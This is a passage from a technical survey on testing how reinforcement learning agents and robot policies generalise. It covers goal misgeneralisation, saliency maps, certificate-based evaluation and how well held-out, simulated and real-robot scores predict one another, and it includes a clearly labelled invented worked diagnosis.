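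Misperception can be hard to distinguish from pursuit of a different goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. When this policy received the game image as input, it handed over control in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when it was absent. When it received only the agent's internal features, it handed over control in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the second policy may have failed to use information that was there. If their conclusion is right, the agent never learned to detect the coin because it could earn full reward without doing so.

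Later work has found similar failures with other targets, but agents do not always prefer the same features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) revisited this test and found that agents that seemed to prefer shape were responding to the colour channel they had happened to use to detect the target. The preference also varied between training runs, so testing one agent could be misleading.

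Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. For 108 agents, they scored each object using some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose. Agents trained on two targets in succession kept some preference for features of the first, so a tester looking for a learned goal may need to check earlier stages of training.

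Randomising the training instances does not always prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found it in grid worlds after standard domain randomisation. Methods that choose training instances by regret, meaning how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return, were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

### Attention maps as evidence

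Attention and saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to affect a network's output most. An explanation of behaviour based on these maps still needs testing. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps, in 11 of the papers. Only three of the claims had additional experimental evidence.

In one experiment by Atrey and colleagues, an agent played Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A saliency map strongly highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which seemed to confirm the popular belief that agents learn to aim for such gaps. The researchers then reflected the bricks, moving the gap to the other side. The highlighting did not move with it, even when they also reflected the ball and paddle. The agent might still have learned to aim for gaps on one side, but the map was not evidence of a general strategy. Atrey and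 colleagues recommend using maps to suggest explanations, then testing them by changing the game.

A map can include the right objects and still mislead. According to Blüml and colleagues, PPO agents playing Pong use the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball, to estimate the ball's height. Maps for these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, so only hiding the opponent or changing its movement reveals how the agents use its paddle.

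The masks used by Salter and colleagues are stronger evidence than most maps because they are part of the network and directly reduce what reaches the policy. In the arm task, they suppressed the extra distractors even in the extrapolation test. But the network computes the mask from the full image, so a distractor could still affect the policy by changing the mask elsewhere. A tester could check for this by recolouring only the objects the mask suppresses. If the mask works as it appears to, the agent's actions should hardly change.

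### Certificates that mark where progress stops

A map describes a single moment, but a long episode may go wrong many steps before it visibly fails. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) trains a network to assess progress at every step. The method applies to families of tasks in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and in which the start or goal is moved a little further with each task.

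A planner provides examples of successful and unsafe episodes from the first few tasks. The network learns to assign each state a number, called its certificate value, that meets four conditions:

- It is at least zero in safe states.
- It falls by at least a minimum amount at each step until the agent reaches the goal.
- It falls from one task to the next.
- It is negative in unsafe states.

If the value starts at 10 and must fall by more than 0.5 per step without going below zero, the agent has to reach the goal within 20 steps. A state where the value does not fall may therefore be where the agent stopped making progress.

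Subramanian and colleagues ran several algorithms on unseen tasks and calculated the percentage of states that violated the conditions. A simulated car had 5 training tasks and 15 unseen ones, and two robot arms had 4 training tasks and 6 unseen ones. Over 10 runs, algorithms with fewer violations tended to solve more unseen tasks. The paper shows this in bar charts and gives no correlation coefficient.

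Task failure and a high percentage of violations occur together partly because every step after a collision counts as a violation, so an early crash produces both. The mathematical guarantee covers only the demonstrations, and the network might be wrong about later tasks or penalise a sensible detour.

The experiments compare overall percentages, so they do not show that the mistakes occurred at the marked states. A tester could check this by letting the planner take over shortly before the first marked state in one run and shortly after it in another. If the planner succeeds only from the earlier point, the agent probably made a decisive mistake between the two.

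### Changing the world and the observation separately

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested whether such models still worked when the surroundings changed but the rules of movement did not. They trained two kinds of model in one room of a grid world, with six runs each, then moved the room to new coordinates, changed its layout or did both. They did this with three kinds of observation: global coordinates, distances to nearby obstacles and a combination of the two.

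Moving the room did not change its layout or rules, so the dynamics stayed the same. But prediction errors grew when the models received global coordinates. Models that received distances were much more stable, and those that received both gave intermediate results. This suggests that the observation caused the larger errors.

The results of changing the layout are harder to interpret. If a model's only input is coordinates, it has no information about where new obstacles are, so some prediction errors are unavoidable. Mesbah and Wu measured one-step prediction errors but not return. To link these errors to a fall in return, a tester would also need to show that giving the agent accurate predictions restores its performance.

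### A worked diagnosis

The published results for the robot arm suggest that visible distractors cause much of the fall, but do not show which of their features misleads the agent. The following invented results show how a tester could find out.

The agent from the start of this section reaches the diamond in all 100 scenes with the usual distractors. With eight more distractors in new textures, it succeeds in 58, and its return falls by 42% of its margin. It fails in the same 42 scenes when the tester repeats them. In 33 of these, the hand goes to one of the extra objects. In six, the hand gets stuck, and the other three show no clear pattern.

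Next, the tester separates what the agent sees from what the arm can touch:

| | No physical bodies | Physical bodies present |
|---|---|---|
| Extra objects missing from the image | 100 successes | 95 successes |
| Extra objects visible in the image | 61 successes | 58 successes |

Making the objects visible reduces the number of successes by 39 even when the arm cannot touch them, so blocked movement is at most a minor cause. Memory is an unlikely explanation because the diamond stays in view throughout. Unfamiliar arm positions are also an unlikely explanation, since the hand starts from its usual pose and turns towards the wrong object within the first few steps.

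When the tester gives the eight extra objects familiar textures, success rises from 58 to 93, so the number of objects is not the main problem. In the 33 scenes where the hand went to an extra object, removing that object from the image restores success in 29, while removing a different extra object restores it in only 4. Of the 33 objects the hand went to, 26 have diagonal stripes, although only a quarter of all the extra objects are striped.

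The tester noticed the stripes by looking at failures, so the idea that stripes cause failures needs to be tested on new scenes. The tester makes two versions of each of 100 new scenes by adding the same object with a plain or a striped texture. The agent succeeds in 98 scenes when the object is plain and 78 when it is striped.

The agent may be mistaking stripes for the edges of a diamond, or it may have learned to go to whatever has the strongest diagonal edges, which in training was always the diamond. These explanations predict nearly the same behaviour, much as they do for the unnoticed coin, and training with striped distractors should help in either case. The tester retrains several agents with additional striped distractors and several others with the same number of additional plain ones. On new scenes like those in the original test, the first group averages 85 successes in 100 and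 the second 60. This is evidence that unfamiliar stripes were the main cause of the fall. The remaining failures need a separate explanation.

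## How well one held-out score predicts another

In the worked diagnosis, agents retrained with striped distractors did better on new scenes with stripes. The developer cannot infer from this how well the agents would perform with a new camera angle or on a real arm. Developers cannot test every change an agent will meet, so much of a held-out test's value depends on how well its score predicts performance under other conditions.

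Even tests that sound alike can give very different scores. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes a robot trained on demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup with nothing else on the table. When tested with other objects in view, it succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts if none of them was red, and in 4 of 50 if one was.

### Level and order

Scores on one test can help predict how high an agent will score on another (the level) or which of several agents will do best on it (the order). *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot policies in simulation and on a real robot, in nine combinations of scene and task. The policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in eight of the nine, but the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 31 percentage points on average.

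Someone choosing between two policies mainly needs the order. Someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to install needs the level.

Most studies report correlations. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Neither detects a constant error. If every policy scored exactly 30 points lower in reality than in simulation, both correlations would still be 1. A report on how well one test predicts another should therefore also give the average difference between their scores.

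### Fixed, random and extreme physics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports an early systematic comparison of interpolation and extrapolation. It uses six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and varies two or three physical factors in each. Every task has three versions. The fixed version keeps all factors at their defaults. The random version draws each factor from an interval around its default at the start of every episode, and the extreme version draws it from the two intervals on either side of that one.

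In HalfCheetah, for example, motor power is 0.9 in the fixed version, 0.7 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 in the extreme version. The extreme version draws every factor from its outer intervals, so a robot with unusual power always has unusual density and friction too.

Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, which gives nine pairs. They measured success rates, with goals such as walking 20 metres, and used five of the nine pairs in their summary scores:

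| | Tested on fixed | Tested on random | Tested on extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on fixed | Default | Extrapolation | Extrapolation |
| Trained on random | not used | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Trained on extreme | not used | not used | not used |

The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, which is the cube root of their product. Rates of 90%, 60% and 30% have an ordinary mean of 60% but a geometric mean of 54.5%. If any rate is 0%, so is the geometric mean, however high the others are. This is probably why PPO's extrapolation score in Pendulum is 0%, since its agents trained on the fixed version never succeeded even on that version. We can't infer from it how well the agents trained on the random version coped with extreme physics.

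The interpolation and extrapolation scores also come from partly different agents. Interpolation uses only agents trained on the random version, while two of the three extrapolation rates come from agents trained on the fixed version. Subtracting one score from the other therefore does not measure how much any single agent's performance drops. To measure that, a tester would compare the random-to-random and random-to-extreme pairs.

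The table gives averages over the six tasks for three algorithms, all with a simple feed-forward network. A2C and PPO are standard algorithms. EPOpt-PPO is a version of PPO that, after an initial phase, learns only from the 10% of episodes with the lowest return. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 ± 6.1 | 76.6 ± 1.5 | 63.7 ± 2.1 |
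| PPO | 78.2 ± 1.5 | 70.6 ± 6.7 | 48.4 ± 3.2 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.4 ± 8.1 | 85.2 ± 6.6 | 59.3 ± 5.8 |

EPOpt-PPO leads A2C by 8.5 points on interpolation but trails it by 4.5 on extrapolation. If the reversal is real, choosing between them by interpolation score would give the worse algorithm for unfamiliar physics. The evidence is weak, though. With five runs each, the 95% intervals extend about 9 points either way for the interpolation difference and 8 for the extrapolation difference, so both include zero.

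The reversal also depends on two tasks. In Hopper, which has a one-legged robot, EPOpt-PPO scores 80.8 on interpolation and A2C scores 11.0. In Pendulum, A2C scores 90.3 on extrapolation and EPOpt-PPO scores 54.7. A2C would lead on both averages without Hopper, and EPOpt-PPO would lead on both without Pendulum.

Packer and colleagues tested ten combinations of algorithm and network. The Spearman correlation between interpolation and extrapolation scores is 0.95 across all ten, but only 0.4 among the four with the highest interpolation scores. Most of the agreement comes from combinations that hardly learned the tasks and so scored low on everything. A high correlation over a wide range of agents may therefore be of little help in choosing among the best few.

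How far scores fall depends partly on how the test is designed. Packer and colleagues set the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one. But in MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90.2) than on interpolation (84.1). Plots of the reward showed that this happened because much of the extreme version has a strong push, which gets the car up the hill in a few steps.

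### When scores lie on a line

Research on image classifiers offers a way to predict models' scores as well as their ranking. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on new images from the training distribution (ordinary accuracy) and on images from changed distributions (shifted accuracy). When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts. Ordinary accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in shifted accuracy for one pair of small-image collections and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years.

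The line appears after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the matching point on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift lowers every transformed score by 0.5, a model with 84% accuracy drops to 69%, and one with 97.7% drops to 93%. Both models are on the same line, and the second falls 4 points rather than 15 only because it started higher.

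Effective robustness corrects for this:

effective robustness = shifted score − shifted score that the line predicts from the ordinary score

In the example, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy and 77% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 8 points, because the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 69%. Miller and colleagues found that training for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing the settings moved models along the line but not off it.

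The pattern has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue from a new hospital, models that scored 95% on the ordinary test scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, the two scores followed a different line for models pretrained on other images than for models trained from scratch. A tester therefore has to check that a line exists for the particular shift and kind of model.

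The method needs many agents with a wide range of ordinary scores, but reinforcement learning studies often have only a few methods with five runs each. The method also suits success rates better than returns, because a probit transformation needs a fixed minimum and maximum, and returns have neither.

### Mild and strong shifts in reinforcement learning

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 11,520 policies, enough to look for a relationship between held-out scores. Each policy controlled a simulated robot finger that had to reach or push a cube. It received its images through one of 240 encoders, networks that compress an image into ten numbers. The encoders had trained on cubes of eight colours, but the policies trained on only four.

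This allowed a mild test, with a cube colour that the encoder had been trained on but the policy had not, and a strong test, with a colour new to both. Reward in training correlated with reward in the mild test on both tasks, but not with reward in the strong test. Almost all the policies had learned the reaching task nearly perfectly, so their training rewards varied little. This may explain the lack of correlation in the strong test, although the same narrow range did not prevent a correlation in the mild test.

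The strong test was a better predictor of performance on a real robot. Träuble and colleagues ran 960 of the reaching policies on the robot without further training, and those that coped with new colours in simulation tended to do better. They also tested a measure that takes less computation. They trained small networks to read the cube's position and other facts from an encoder's output, then measured the networks' errors on shifted images. Encoders with small errors tended to produce policies that did well under the same kind of shift. Träuble and colleagues report rank correlations but no fitted line, so their results indicate which agents should do better but do not give effective robustness.

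In robot imitation learning, individual models can depart far from the general trend. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 pretrained image encoders on ten simulated tasks, with changes in lighting and texture and added distractors. Encoders with higher success in training conditions tended to have higher success under these shifts, but one encoder's success fell from 39.9% in training conditions to 6.6% under the shifts. Two encoders designed for robots clearly beat standard ones in training conditions but generalised less well than encoders trained on ordinary photographs.

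*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces a 2025 study of robot policies. In the original study, policies trained by reinforcement learning succeeded about 94% of the time in familiar conditions and 75% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 78% and 55% for policies trained only on demonstrations. Two methods are not enough to fit a line, so we cannot tell whether reinforcement learning added robustness beyond what its higher score in familiar conditions would predict.

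### The same robots under several shifts

The contrast between mild and strong shifts appears again in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which tests four robot policies on increasingly degraded images, with 600 attempts per policy and level. π0.5 led at every level up to the third. These are the success rates of the other three:

| Policy | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
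|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 96.2% | 95.7% | 69.7% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 67.3% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 32.0% | 1.3% |

At the first two levels, the three policies ranked in the same order as on clean images. At the third, OpenVLA-OFT moved from last to first, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. At the fourth, almost every attempt failed. The policies used different camera views and image processing, so the reversal may not be due to the models themselves.

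Changing the type of shift can also change the order. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranks five policies on a real robot under changes to the image, the layout of the scene, the wording of instructions and the objects to be handled. The published rankings allow us to calculate the Spearman correlation for each pair of changes:

| | Layout | Wording | New objects |
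|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Layout | | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wording | | | 0.5 |

The average is 0.65. GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots, came first when the image changed but fourth when the wording changed. π0.5 came first or second on all four tests, so a user who wanted only a good all-round policy could have found it with any one of them. Some of the disagreement must be chance, because each policy made about 45 attempts per type of change, which gives each success rate a standard error of up to 7 points.

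In *HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots, GR00T N1.7 had the highest success rate under six of seven shifts. π0.5 had the highest under the seventh, when the camera moved, although its overall average was lower (17.8% compared with 20.0%).

Results at some factor values can also predict results at others. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a statistical model to a real robot's test results and uses it to predict success for other object positions, camera angles and table heights. The predictions were accurate even for values outside the policy's training range. Changing the camera and the table height together reduced performance by roughly the sum of their separate effects. This made prediction easier than it would be for the pairs of changes Fei and colleagues tested, where each change made the other's effect worse.

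All these comparisons assume that the policies run under the same settings. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) shows how much the settings matter in LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark by Fei and colleagues that adds technical parameters to the end of most instructions. Removing these parameters raised the success rates of two small models by up to 51.7 points but changed those of the other eight by at most 8.2. Changing how many actions a policy carries out before its next observation also affected models differently, and such changes sometimes reversed the ranking of two models.

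### Language-model agents in other domains

A more drastic test gives an agent a different task altogether. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 8 billion parameters in one text environment, then tested it in three others. The four environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks; and SciWorld, which has similar but harder tasks in a laboratory.

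Each experiment was repeated three times. The table gives success rates for agents that first learned from example episodes in every environment except Sokoban. Results in an agent's own training environment are in bold.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
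| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell after reinforcement learning. (Another table in the paper gives 17.8 instead of 30.5 for ALFWorld agents in WebShop, which would make that fall larger.) A developer who saw only the scores in bold would have concluded that every agent had improved.

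An agent's training score alone did not determine how well it did in other environments. The ALFWorld agents gained most in their own environment and did worst elsewhere. To test whether learning one task better means losing more of the others, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agents for twice as long. Those agents also reached 82.5% in their own environment, yet still ranked above the ALFWorld agents elsewhere. Task similarity was also a poor predictor. Sokoban agents did better in SciWorld than ALFWorld agents did, although ALFWorld resembles SciWorld far more than Sokoban does.

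Liu and colleagues suggest that training in environments with long observations and long plans preserves other skills better. They call this evidence only indicative because it comes from four environments. They tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes. Total success in the other environments rose by between 6% and 33%, depending on the training environment, compared with the same training without the extra text.

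Scores on held-out benchmarks can also barely change, or even fall, when performance on the training task improves. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports on small language models trained with reinforcement learning on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. The models improved greatly on questions like those in training. On one held-out benchmark, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. On another, one trained model's score fell from 27% to 14.5%.

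### Simulated and real robots

Tests on real robots are slow, so developers would like to replace most of them with simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compares its real-robot rankings of policies with those from three simulators. Each policy performed matching tasks in simulation and on real robots under the same types of change, with 20 simulated attempts for every 5 real ones.

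| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it when the image changed. REALM's average correlation is only slightly above the 0.65 between real tests with different types of change. Single correlations are also unreliable with five policies, since a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

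Other studies have found closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would see. Its scores for eight policies had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a public leaderboard of real-robot tests. The correlation rose with the number of trials. Because the simulated episodes started from the same conditions as the real ones, the result shows that the network can stand in for a known test but does not show that it can predict performance in new places.

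*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. It includes policies saved partway through training, which are useful for checking whether a simulator can track progress. But these policies also widen the range of ability, which tends to raise the correlation, as the weak algorithms did in the study by Packer and colleagues.

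How well one score predicts another can also depend on the type of shift. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video model predicted real success well when the background changed or distractors appeared. When the policies had to handle unfamiliar objects, they all had low success rates, which made them harder to tell apart. Morgan and colleagues compared simulation with a real robot on five tasks and found that simulation predicted which changes reduced performance more, but not the exact success rates.

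### Tuning to a shifted test

Scores on one test can stop predicting scores on another once developers use one of the tests to improve their agents. Suppose an agent's score on test A depends equally on general robustness and on features peculiar to that test, such as its list of colours. Test B depends on the same general robustness and on its own peculiarities. If each part varies independently between agents with a standard deviation of 5 points, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

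A developer who makes 20 such agents and keeps the one with the highest score on A can expect it to be about 13 points above average on A, but only about 7 on B. These figures assume that both tests measure scores exactly, so running more episodes would not reduce the difference. If the developer then trains on the colours from test A, the agent's score on A may rise by another 15 points while its score on B stays the same. Test A is then an interpolation test for those colours, because they are now part of the training distribution.

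The real-robot comparison of five policies gives some evidence of this. The researchers fine-tuned the policies on 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations per task from REALM before testing them there. A little fine-tuning helped the policies adjust to the simulator's appearance and raised the average Spearman correlation with real results from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations gave the best agreement overall. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably accurately, but it was worse at predicting which changes do most harm than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulated tasks and become less sensitive to changes such as new wording. They chose the best amount of fine-tuning using the same real results, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller with new policies.

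Developers can often tune without using the shifted test. Packer and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by its success on the version of the environment it trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest adding irrelevant text until success in the training environment starts to fall. If a developer needs a shifted test for tuning, the final test should use a different type of change. For example, an agent tuned on new colours could be tested with a new camera angle. Like any test set, that second test needs replacing once its results have influenced the next version of the agent.
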